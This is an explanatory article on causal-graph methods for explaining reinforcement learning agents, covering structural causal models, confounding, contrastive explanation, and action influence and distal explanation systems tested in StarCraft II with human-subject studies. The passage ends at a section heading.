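# Causal-Graph Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Agents

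## What a causal graph can say about an agent's decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, self-driving cars and healthcare, usually with a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and outputs an action without a reason for it. A causal-graph explanation is one attempt to supply the reason from outside. Researchers draw, or fit to data, a diagram whose nodes are quantities a person understands (the number of barracks in a war game, the distance to the car ahead) and whose arrows mean that changing one quantity changes another. They then use the diagram to answer "why did it do that?" Several groups have built such systems since 2019. Their diagrams look similar but often represent different things, and a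 few definitions are needed to distinguish them.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to an assumption: once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to a forecast of the next state. A policy π is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

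*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a toy task from the planning literature in which a robot has to bring a user coffee. Six yes-or-no variables make up the state: whether the robot is at the right location (L), is wet (W), has an umbrella (Umb) and has coffee (C), whether it is raining (Rn), and whether the user has coffee (Usr). That gives 64 possible states. The robot can go, buy coffee, get the umbrella or deliver the coffee. If, for illustration, a delivery earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, a delivery two steps away is worth 0.81 now and one three steps away is worth 0.729, so every detour lowers the delivery's present value.

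Someone who knows P and R can compute the best policy from the Bellman equation, V\*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)], which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it. Reinforcement learning mostly deals with cases where P and R are unavailable. Model-based methods start from a model of the environment or build one from experience. Model-free methods adjust the policy, or a set of action values Q(s, a), directly from rewards. After model-free training, the coffee robot might store the number 0.81 for "go" in some state. This number summarizes how well things tend to turn out, but it doesn't record that going leads to the user or that rain makes robots wet. In this sense, a model-free agent has no explicit account of consequences.

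A model-free agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions internally, although its training never required it to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a model-free agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The study searched the network's internal representations for planning-related concepts and found plans that predict the long-term effects of actions. It then altered the representations to check that the plans influence what the agent does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) went on to reverse-engineer much of the mechanism that builds the plans. But these predictions are encoded in network activations and took a research project to find, so an explanation in terms like "umbrella" and "wet" still has to come from somewhere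 else.

### Structural causal models

The formal object behind most of these explanations is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and P(U) is the probability distribution over them. V is the set of endogenous variables, the ones the model accounts for. F contains one function for each endogenous variable, and each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes:

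Vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ are the direct causes ("parents") inside the model and uᵢ the relevant outside factors. The causal graph has an arrow from every parent to its child. It keeps the information about which variables enter which equation and drops the equations themselves, so many different models share one graph.

In the coffee task, rain is exogenous because nothing the robot does affects it, and the other five variables are endogenous. The robot's earlier actions determine L, C and Umb. The paper gives one equation, equivalent to Usr = C AND L, meaning the user has coffee if the robot has coffee and is in the right place. For illustration, we add a second equation, W = Rn AND NOT Umb, and assume it rains on 30% of days and the robot carries its umbrella on half of all days, regardless of the weather.

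In this example, the user has coffee (Usr = 1), with C = 1 and L = 1. Setting either C or L to 0 gives Usr = 0 in the equation, while changing the weather leaves Usr at 1. Having the coffee and being in the right place are therefore causes of the user's having coffee, and rain is not. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as the "actual cause". *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) uses a stricter definition under which a cause may have no superfluous members, so C = 1 and L = 1 are two separate causes. The choice of definition makes little difference here, but it determines how long an explanation gets.

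An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the model. It replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, emptying a bucket of water over the robot is the intervention do(W = 1), and the chance of rain stays at 30%. If somebody had only seen that the robot was wet, the chance of rain would be 100%, because only rain makes robots wet in this model.

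A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a situation that has already occurred if one thing had been different. If the robot comes back wet and without its umbrella, we can ask whether it would have stayed dry with one. We first use the facts to infer the outside conditions: W = 1 and Umb = 0 imply Rn = 1. We then set Umb to 1, keep the rain, and recompute. This gives W = 0, so the robot would have stayed dry. Keeping the rain is the important step. *Causal Reasoning* (Lagnado, 2024) gives the example of a small barn fire that a sprinkler puts out. When asked whether the barn would have burned down without the sprinkler, people generally understand that there would still have been a fire, rather than inferring from the inactive sprinkler that there was none.

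Bareinboim and colleagues label the three activities seeing, doing and imagining. Deng and colleagues cite a theorem showing that answers to questions of one kind almost never determine the answers to questions of the next kind. A recording of an agent's play, however long, is therefore not enough to determine the causal graph. Someone has to add assumptions, for instance by drawing the arrows by hand or by asserting that no relevant variable is missing from the data.

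Any MDP can be rewritten as a structural causal model whose endogenous variables are the state, action and reward at each step. The policy is then the equation for the action, and replacing one policy with another is an intervention on that equation.

### Confounders

An arrow in a causal graph is most often wrong because of a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes them change together although neither affects the other. For example, an invented dataset might contain 200 snapshots from a strategy game, half from early play and half from late. Both sides tend to build barracks as the game goes on, and neither responds to the other.

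| Stage | Opponent has barracks, when the agent has some | Opponent has barracks, when the agent has none |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Late | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All snapshots | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Across all the snapshots, the agent's barracks look like a strong cause of the opponent's. Within either stage, the association is exactly zero, and so is the treatment effect, which is the change in an outcome from changing one variable while holding the others fixed. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) adds elapsed game time to its variables during training for this reason.

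Confounding can also make a real effect appear reversed. In an example adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give treatment 1 to the youngest 80% of patients and treatment 0 to the oldest 20%. With age rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, patients recover if their age is below 0.4 on treatment 0 or below 0.3 on treatment 1. In the hospital's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are older than 0.8, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, compared with 30% for treatment 1.

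Records of an agent's play resemble those hospital records because the state affects both the action the policy chooses and what happens next. If an agent attacks only when it is already ahead, victories will follow its attacks even in games where attacking contributed nothing.

### Three things a graph may describe

Suppose the coffee robot fetches its umbrella on a wet morning, and someone asks why.

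A graph of how the world responds to actions has arrows from the umbrella and the rain to whether the robot is wet, so it supports the answer that the umbrella keeps the robot dry. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used this kind of graph in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their "action influence models" are structural causal models with an action attached to each arrow. They argue that a policy alone is not enough to answer "why not?" questions. A policy maps situations to actions, but explaining why an action was not taken requires some estimate of where it would have led.

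But suppose training has left the robot fetching the umbrella whenever it has no coffee, whether or not it is raining. A graph of what the policy's choice depends on then has an arrow from C to the action and none from Rn. The umbrella still keeps the robot dry, but that has nothing to do with why this robot fetched it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an explanation of the actual decision-making process. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that action influence models provide justifications, and adds a decision tree fitted to the agent's recorded choices. Such a tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent. Nashed and Goldman put the policy itself into a graph, with state variables at the top, the state those variables jointly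 determine in the middle and the action at the bottom. They then hold the policy fixed while they vary the state.

The remaining target is the computation that produced the policy. Nashed and Goldman's other model represents rewards, transition probabilities and state values as nodes, with arrows that follow the arithmetic of the Bellman equation. Suppose it is raining, getting wet incurs a penalty w one step from now, and fetching the umbrella delays delivery from two steps away to three. Going straight out is worth 0.81 − 0.9w and fetching the umbrella first is worth 0.729, so the robot fetches it when w is above 0.09. For example, going straight out is worth 0.36 at w = 0.5, so the robot fetches the umbrella, but 0.765 at w = 0.05, so it goes without. The size of the penalty is therefore a cause of the action in this graph. A designer who suspects a badly chosen reward would want a node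 for the penalty, which the other two graphs lack. The method suits agents whose rewards and transition probabilities can be written down, because the graph is built from them.

Some causal graphs mix information about the environment with information about the agent. Zhang and colleagues' graphs link changes in unit counts during games played by trained agents, so an arrow may reflect a rule of the game, such as barracks producing soldiers, or a habit of the agents. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour and explicitly make no claim to recover its internal reasoning.

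The word "level" causes similar trouble, because writers on explanation use it in at least four senses. It can refer to how coarse the variables are. In MicroRTS, the strategy game that Zhang and colleagues study, the raw state is a block of 16 × 16 × 27 numbers, or 6,912, whereas a node in their graph might be the number of enemy barracks. It can refer to distance in time, between what an action changes at once and what that change later makes possible. It can refer to the component of the decision problem to which the explanation attributes the decision, such as a feature of the state, a reward or a transition probability. And it can refer to scope, where a global graph summarises behaviour over many episodes and a local model, with weighted arrows, covers a single situation. An explanation can therefore be high-level in one sense and low-level in another, as when a local model of a single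 situation has coarse variables.

### Why causes, and why contrasts

Part of the case for causal graphs is psychological. Lagnado describes an emerging view in cognitive science that people have mental causal models and run them to compare what happened with what might have happened. Some of the evidence comes from eye-tracking. When people judge whether one object caused another's path in a collision, they look at where the second object would have gone without the collision. If people already think this way, they should find an explanation in the form of a causal model easy to understand.

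The explanation papers regularly cite the psychologist Steven Sloman's book *Causal Models*, but some make his view of human causal reasoning sound less qualified than it is. In Exploring Geopolitics' *Introducing Steven Sloman*, he calls people's causal reasoning very sophisticated, but adds that they learn less from correlations than they could and find it harder to reason from effect to cause than from cause to effect. That difficulty should matter here because someone diagnosing a faulty agent starts from the bad result and works backwards.

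The case for contrasts comes largely from Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. He concludes that people usually ask why P (the "fact") happened rather than Q (the "foil"), even when they leave Q unspoken. They also expect one or two selected causes instead of the complete set. If a barn burns down, for example, they want to hear about the dropped cigarette rather than the oxygen, which is also present in barns that don't burn. Statistical generalisations don't satisfy them unless accompanied by a cause.

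*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) turns this into a definition within structural causal models. The definition builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's "difference condition": to explain why P rather than Q, cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. A full explanation of why an image classifier labelled a picture a crow would have to cite the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. An explanation of why it chose crow rather than magpie can leave out everything the two birds share and cite the magpie's white plumage. The larger the graph, the more a contrastive explanation can leave out, but it must use the foil (Q) that the questioner has in mind. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

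Not all philosophers accept that every explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber allow for plain questions with no implied foil. People ask these out of curiosity, and answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. The dispute matters less to people building explanation systems, because either way a contrastive answer about one event is easier to produce than a full account of a model.

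An explanation can suit the way people think and still be wrong about the agent. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might work better than the true cause. This is why researchers are interested in fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does and what its actions depend on.

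## Action influence models in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues released the first version of their action influence model in 2019 and presented the finished paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2020. To answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about a model-free agent, they train a rough model of its actions' consequences alongside it, without changing the agent itself.

Their main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other. According to *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019), supply depots let a player have more units, and barracks produce marines, the basic soldiers. *StarCraft II* (2017), which presented the game as a challenge for reinforcement learning, includes a practice task in which the agent must build workers, collect resources, and build depots,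 then barracks, before it can train marines.

Madumal and colleagues reduce the full match to four actions and nine variables. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit or attack. The variables are the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks; the enemy's location; the number, health and location of the agent's units; and the numbers of units and buildings destroyed.

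### One equation for each variable and action

An ordinary structural causal model has one equation per variable. An action influence model has one per variable and action. Formally, it is a pair (Sₐ, F), in which Sₐ = (U, V, R, A) lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables, the values each variable can take, and the agent's actions. For every variable X and every action A that influences it, F contains an equation for the effect on X of doing A. (Strictly, there is one equation per set of actions, but each arrow in the StarCraft II graph carries a single action.)

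The size of the agent's army is an example. It depends on depots and barracks only when the agent is training units, so the equation is

units ← F(depots, barracks), for the action "train".

The graph has twelve labelled arrows. Barracks produce soldiers only when the player orders them to, and the label on the arrow from barracks to soldiers records that condition.

| Action | Arrows with this label |
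|---|---|
| Build supply depot | One, from workers to supply depots |
| Build barracks | One, into barracks |
| Train | Two, from supply depots and from barracks to the agent's units |
| Attack | Eight, from the army's number, health and location and the enemy's location to destroyed units and destroyed buildings |

Destroyed units and destroyed buildings have no outgoing arrows, and the definition treats any such end point as a reward variable.

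The graph was drawn by hand, and the choice of nodes limits the possible explanations. For example, buildings in StarCraft II cost minerals, but the graph has no node for minerals, so the model can't be used to explain that the agent didn't build barracks because it had too few minerals.

The system learns only the equations from data. At each step of the agent's training, it stores the state, action, reward and next state, using a standard technique called experience replay. It then draws random batches of these steps and fits the equations by regression, using each step only for the equations that belong to the action taken. For example, a step on which the agent built a supply depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. Any regression method works, and the human study used linear regression.

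Suppose the fitted equation is depots = 0.25 × workers, which predicts 3 depots for 12 workers. No rule of the game sets this ratio, so the coefficient must partly reflect the proportions in which this agent tends to build. The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the equations as modelling the environment rather than the policy, but data from an agent's own play can't fully separate the two.

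Madumal and colleagues claim little precision for the equations, but argue that an approximate equation can still be good enough to explain a single situation, and that drawing the arrows is much easier than learning a full model of the environment. They add that the arrows can be tested with data, but the only computed test they report measures how well the whole model predicts actions. A model with a wrong arrow could still do well on that test.

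### From an action to its reward

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the system finds the arrow labelled with that action and starts from the variable it points to, the number of depots. It then follows the arrows until it reaches variables with no outgoing arrows. The chain runs from depots to the agent's units, and then to destroyed units and destroyed buildings. This chain and the current values of its variables form a "complete explanation". In the paper's example, the values are 1 depot, 22 units, 10 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings.

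For a large graph, a complete explanation could be too long to be useful. "Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens" therefore defines a minimally complete explanation, which includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables, and the variables immediately before the rewards. The first gives the immediate reason for the action, and the others give its goal. The paper cites psychological research by McClure and Hilton, who found that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action.

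In the depot example, the short and long versions are identical because the only variable between depots and the rewards comes immediately before the rewards. They would differ in a more detailed graph. If depots raised a population limit, the limit allowed more marines, and the marines destroyed enemy units, the minimally complete explanation would mention depots, marines and destroyed units but leave out the limit. The paper calls this a simple rule and acknowledges that others are possible, such as choosing variables according to what the listener already knows. When there were several chains, the 2019 version of the paper also chose the one whose current values were furthest from their optimal values, on the theory that the most surprising facts are the most helpful.

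The later arrows in the chain are labeled with other actions. Depots lead to more units only if the agent trains some, and units destroy buildings only if the agent attacks. The explanation for building a depot therefore depends on two actions the agent has not yet taken. The graph shows that a path to the reward exists, but it gives no evidence that this agent will follow it.

### "Why not build barracks?"

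In the paper's worked example, an agent builds a supply depot when an observer might have expected barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and 10 units and 7 buildings have been destroyed.

The system compares this situation with a second one, the "counterfactual instantiation", which is meant to describe the best conditions for building barracks. The second situation is the same except that there are 3 supply depots. The system applies the difference condition by discarding everything the two situations share, which leaves only the number of depots, 1 in the first and 3 in the second. It then adds the rewards that the actual action contributes to. A template turns the result into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, as the goal is to have more destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

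The formal definition doesn't fully account for the figure of 3 supply depots. It keeps the causes of the rejected action at their current values and uses the equations to recompute the variables downstream of it. The agent's units and the rewards are downstream of barracks, but supply depots are not. The paper says elsewhere that the example needs the "optimal/maximum" value of the depot variable at that moment. The 3 probably comes from the fitted depot equation, which takes the number of workers as its input. If so, the explanation amounts to "an agent with 12 workers would normally have 3 depots, and this one has 1".

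The first half of the sentence, that the agent builds depots to have more depots, is close to a tautology. The sentence also leaves out the shortfall of two depots, which appears only in the underlying calculation. Including it would be useful because it distinguishes this moment from one in which barracks would have been the better choice.

These counterfactuals are also less exact than the one about the wet robot, where the rain was inferred from the facts and kept fixed. The action influence model skips that step because it sets every variable in the actual situation directly from the state. When it simulates an alternative, it uses a fitted regression to predict a typical value, which doesn't account for chance events in that particular game. "Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens" describes the reasoning as approximate.

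### Predicting the next action by computer

Madumal and colleagues assumed that a model too inaccurate to predict the agent's next action would be of no use to a person, so they tested action prediction before involving any people. For the current state, they used each fitted equation to predict its variable and recorded the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. They then predicted the action attached to the equation with the largest difference.

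In the barracks example, the depot equation would predict 3 depots when the agent has 1, a gap of 2. Suppose the other equations predicted 2 barracks, 22 units, 11 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings. Their gaps would be 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the procedure would correctly name "build supply depot".

This relies on an assumption, described in the paper as an approximation, that the agent is trying to follow the best policy and will take whichever action does most to correct the variable furthest from its proper value. As printed, the procedure also ignores whether a variable is too high or too low, and how large the gap is relative to the predicted value. An agent with 5 depots where the equation predicts 3 also has a gap of 2, so the procedure could again name "build supply depot", even though the agent already has two depots too many. A shortfall of 3 marines out of 25 would outrank a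 shortfall of 2 depots out of 3.

The procedure was tested on StarCraft II and five standard benchmark tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Each test used an agent trained with a different algorithm and measured accuracy over 100 episodes after training. The last three columns give the percentage of actions predicted correctly with each way of fitting the equations.

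| Task | Variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

Accuracy ranges from about 57% on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, to 94.7% on StarCraft II. The paper attributes the StarCraft II result to the game's clear causal structure, and the BipedalWalker result to its continuous actions, because the robot applies forces of any strength to its joints, whereas the model is designed for a short list of distinct actions. Neural networks were only slightly more accurate than linear regression. The equations don't feed back into the policy, so they don't change how the agent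 plays, and the only overhead is the 0.001 to 3.33 seconds it took to fit them.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent took each action. If the StarCraft II agent attacked on 90% of steps, a procedure that always predicted "attack" would score 90%. The paper gives neither the frequencies nor such a baseline. The test also evaluates the equations together with the assumption about how the agent chooses, so a low score could be due to either. In a high-scoring case like StarCraft II, the model's predictions evidently match the agent's actions, but the reasons behind them could differ because the procedure never uses the agent's policy.

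### The study with 120 people

The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 30 to each of four groups. Participants were 19 to 59 years old and rated their StarCraft II experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average. Each session took about 40 minutes.

All participants watched clips from a 22-minute recording of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. They first learned to recognise the agent's actions from five clips, and those who then couldn't identify the actions did not continue. The rest watched five more clips of 15 seconds each. After each one, they could ask as many "why?" or "why not?" questions about actions as they liked. The groups with causal explanations received each answer as a sentence with the relevant part of the graph.

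One group received explanations from the graph described above. Another received them from a finer version that split the agent's actions into more basic "atomic" ones. A comparison group received "relevant variable" explanations of the form "action A is likely to increase variable P". The remaining group had only the video.

The relevant-variable explanations take their wording from a template in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009). The original method requires known transition probabilities and rewards. It calculates how often the recommended action will lead to each rewarded outcome and multiplies that frequency by the reward. It then presents the largest of these products, adding more until the total is enough to prove that no other action could be better. In a system that advised students on courses, one or two products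 were always enough. The StarCraft II version leaves out the frequencies and the proof, so beating it is evidence that a causal chain improves on a single link, but not that it improves on Khan and colleagues' method.

The test used eight new 10-second clips. After each one, participants chose among descriptions of what the agent would do next or answered "I don't know". Four clips could be explained by a causal chain that participants had already seen, with different values. The other four showed new behaviour that participants could work out by combining chains.

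A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would therefore score 8, just below the video-only group's average of 8.53. However, the point for "I don't know" had little effect on the results. The paper also reports means without it, and they are almost the same, so only a handful of the 960 answers can have been "I don't know". These rescored means can also be converted into the share of predictions that were correct.

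| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Mean with no points for "I don't know" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 10.90 | 68% |
| Finer causal graph | 10.20 | 10.10 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 8.93 | 56% |
| Video only | 8.53 | 8.47 | 53% |

The causal explanations helped people get about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with about 4.2 for people who had only watched the video.

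In an overall test, the groups differed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.003). The groups were then compared in pairs, with a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph and video only | 2.400 | 0.534 to 4.265 | 0.006 |
| Causal graph and relevant variable | 1.966 | 0.101 to 3.832 | 0.034 |
| Finer graph and video only | 1.666 | −0.198 to 3.532 | 0.097 |
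| Finer graph and relevant variable | 1.233 | −0.632 to 3.098 | 0.316 |
| Causal graph and finer graph | 0.733 | −1.132 to 2.598 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variable and video only | 0.433 | −1.432 to 2.298 | 0.930 |

The ordinary causal graph beat both comparison groups, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Against relevant-variable explanations, the interval runs from 0.05 to nearly 2 extra correct predictions. The paper's running text attaches the first two p-values to the wrong pairs.

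The finer graph had the same causal form as the ordinary one and more detail, yet its users did not do significantly better than people who received no explanation. If causal structure were enough to make an explanation work, both graphs should have helped. The researchers were concerned that large graphs could overwhelm people, and the extra detail may have made the useful part harder to find. But the study doesn't establish that the detail hurt, because the difference between the two causal groups is small and well within chance. With 30 people per group, the finer graph could have been nearly as good as the ordinary one or no better than no explanation.

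Within the causal-graph group, people who asked more questions didn't score detectably better (p = 0.33). People with more StarCraft II experience didn't either, which the authors suggest may be because their scenario differs from the standard game. Participants did slightly worse on the clips with new behaviour than on the familiar ones.

### What participants thought of the explanations

After each clip in the question phase, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on a scale developed by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists the items, which cover whether an explanation is satisfying, whether it is detailed and complete enough, and whether the person now knows how the system works.

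| Rating | Causal graph minus video only | p | Causal graph minus relevant variable | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.707 | 0.061 | 0.873 | 0.012 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.746 | 0.039 | 1.013 | 0.002 |
| Satisfying | 0.633 | 0.082 | 0.740 | 0.029 |
| Understanding | 0.326 | 0.497 | 0.400 | 0.316 |

People preferred the causal explanations to the relevant-variable ones on three of the four ratings. The causal explanations scored significantly higher than video with no explanation only for detail. The relevant-variable group gave lower average ratings than the video-only group on all four, so a limited explanation may irritate people more than none.

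Self-rated understanding didn't differ significantly in either comparison. This is surprising, because the causal group did better on the prediction test, which was meant to measure understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* warns mostly of the opposite problem, that people feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The causal group may have picked up a few patterns, such as that an agent short of depots builds depots, without gaining any sense of how the agent works. Or the difference in ratings may have been real but too small to detect with groups of 30.

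The researchers also expected better understanding to lead to more trust. At the end of the session, participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. None of the four ratings differed significantly between groups, although the causal groups had high averages. The researchers suggest that trust needs more interaction, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, the null result isn't a failure of the explanations, because a good explanation of a mediocre player should help people see that it is mediocre.

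### How much the prediction test measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cite this study as an example of testing whether people can predict an agent's next action. They favour such tests over opinion surveys because the answers are easy to check and the method works in almost any environment. But they point out that the next action may be easy to guess and reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Someone could learn to predict the next building without knowing the agent's overall strategy or when it would fail.

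*Measures for explainable AI* recommends that people also explain their predictions and state how confident they are. Madumal and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, but they report using the answers only to exclude people who wrote gibberish or just a word or two. Analyzing the remaining answers might have shown whether participants were reasoning along the causal chains or relying on a simpler cue.

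*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* provides a partial retest, comparing action influence explanations with no explanations among 90 people who each made four predictions in each of three StarCraft II scenarios. In the scenario most like the original, people with explanations were right 53% of the time and those without 38%, a gap of 15 percentage points that is about the same as in the first study. The difference was significant in a test that counted every prediction separately (p = 0.019) but narrowly missed significance in a pairwise t-test (p = 0.056). Accuracy was 71% with explanations and 62% without in a rescue mission, and 50% and 46% in a task where participants had to choose their own next move to help the agent. Neither of these differences was significant. The explanations probably help people foresee the agent's next move in the kind of game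 they were designed for, but the evidence that they help elsewhere is weak.

### Limits of a hand-drawn graph

The authors acknowledge that their approach has a weakness, which is that it needs a ready-made causal graph. *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Madumal's summary of his doctoral work, adds that supplying one is not always possible, especially in fully autonomous settings. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies the hand-crafted model as the shortcoming of this line of work, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data instead. Someone who knows StarCraft II can manage to draw nine variables and twelve arrows for a simplified match. Drawing a graph would be much harder for a task that nobody understands well, which is where an explanation would be most useful.

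A hand-drawn graph also builds its author's beliefs about the game into every explanation. If an expert forgets an arrow, more replayed experience will not add it, because the regression only estimates the strength of existing arrows. The explanations would still sound sensible, since they would match what a knowledgeable person expects the agent to be doing.

The model also has acknowledged limits of scale. It needs a finite list of actions, and the human study used linear equations for only nine variables. Madumal's doctoral summary proposes handling larger graphs by adjusting the level of detail to what the listener knows.

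Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, which adding more variables would not solve. In a strategy game with many units, each type of unit can do only a few things. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base will be present whenever those units are destroying the base, because attacking is all they can do. A viewer could learn as much by watching the game. The objection is strongest for the arrows nearest the action, such as the one from building a depot to having one. It is weaker for the rest of the chain, because a newcomer may not know that depots matter because they allow a larger army.

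## Distal explanations: what an action makes possible later

An action influence model's explanation of a supply depot depends on later actions, training soldiers and attacking, but doesn't mention them. Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a second system that names such later actions. (The revised version of the paper has the title *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.)

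### How people explain an agent's behaviour

The researchers first collected explanations from people. They showed 30 participants agents playing StarCraft II, along with one of three kinds of commentary: a plain description of the scene, statements about which variable an action was likely to increase, or causal explanations from the first system. Each participant then watched eight new examples of behaviour and wrote an explanation of each, for a total of 240 explanations.

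The researchers sorted what participants wrote into nine themes using grounded theory, a method in which the analyst derives the categories from the texts. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the situation. Future actions came third. One participant wrote that the AI would "want to have barracks so that it can then train soldiers".

None of the commentaries included a place for a future action, so participants probably weren't copying a format they had just seen. But a reference to the future doesn't always describe a dependency. For example, "It will train soldiers and then attack" states the order of events, but not that the training makes the attack possible. StarCraft II also has many prerequisites to mention, and people might talk about the future much less when explaining how an agent balances a pole.

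The researchers connect these remarks to the opportunity chain, a concept from the psychologists Denis Hilton and John McClure in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water allows ice to form overnight, and a driver slips on the ice. Miller contrasts this with an "unfolding" chain, in which each event brings about the next. For example, flipping a light switch sends a current to the lamp, and the current lights it. Installing the switch is an enabling event, since it only makes it possible for someone to flip the switch later.

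In the game, building barracks (A) enables the agent to train marines (B), which gives it a larger army (C). B follows only if the agent chooses to train them. Madumal and colleagues call B the "distal action" and define it as the action that depends most on the current one. The term can be confusing because in Miller's summary of Hilton's work, the distal event is the earlier one, A.

### A model of the game and a model of the player

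The second system also corrects a problem in the first. In the original version of the paper, Madumal and colleagues say they made the change because the structural equations predicted the agent's actions poorly. In the revised version, they add a conceptual reason: the equations model the environment, so they can justify an action without showing why the policy chose it.

Suppose two agents play the same game. One builds barracks whenever it has fewer than three, and the other builds them whenever an enemy comes into view. Barracks lead to soldiers in both cases, so an explanation based on the game's causal graph is the same for both agents: they built barracks to have more soldiers and destroy more enemies. To predict what either agent will do next, an observer needs to know the conditions under which that agent builds barracks.

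The first system avoided this problem by assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally. If an agent always does what is best, the reasons an action is good are at least a fair guide to when the agent will choose it. But people most need explanations of agents with bad habits, and the assumption is weakest for those agents.

Krajna, Brcic and colleagues argue in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) that a truthful explanation must take the decision-maker's computational process into account. The second system doesn't meet this stricter standard, because it imitates the agent's choices without examining how the agent's network computes them.

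*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a theorem about agents that choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions on their environment. Under two assumptions, and for almost all decision problems of the type the theorem covers, these agents' policies contain enough information to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects their reward. The proof mixes two interventions in varying proportions to find the proportion at which the best decision changes. But the theorem requires optimal policies for all these altered environments, and an agent trained on one version of StarCraft II provides only one policy, which may be far from optimal.

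Madumal and colleagues argue that a copy of the policy is not enough either, because it doesn't show that the agent may choose some actions for what they make possible later. Their system therefore combines a model of the agent's choices with the causal graph and a predictor of later actions.

### Combining a tree, a graph and a network

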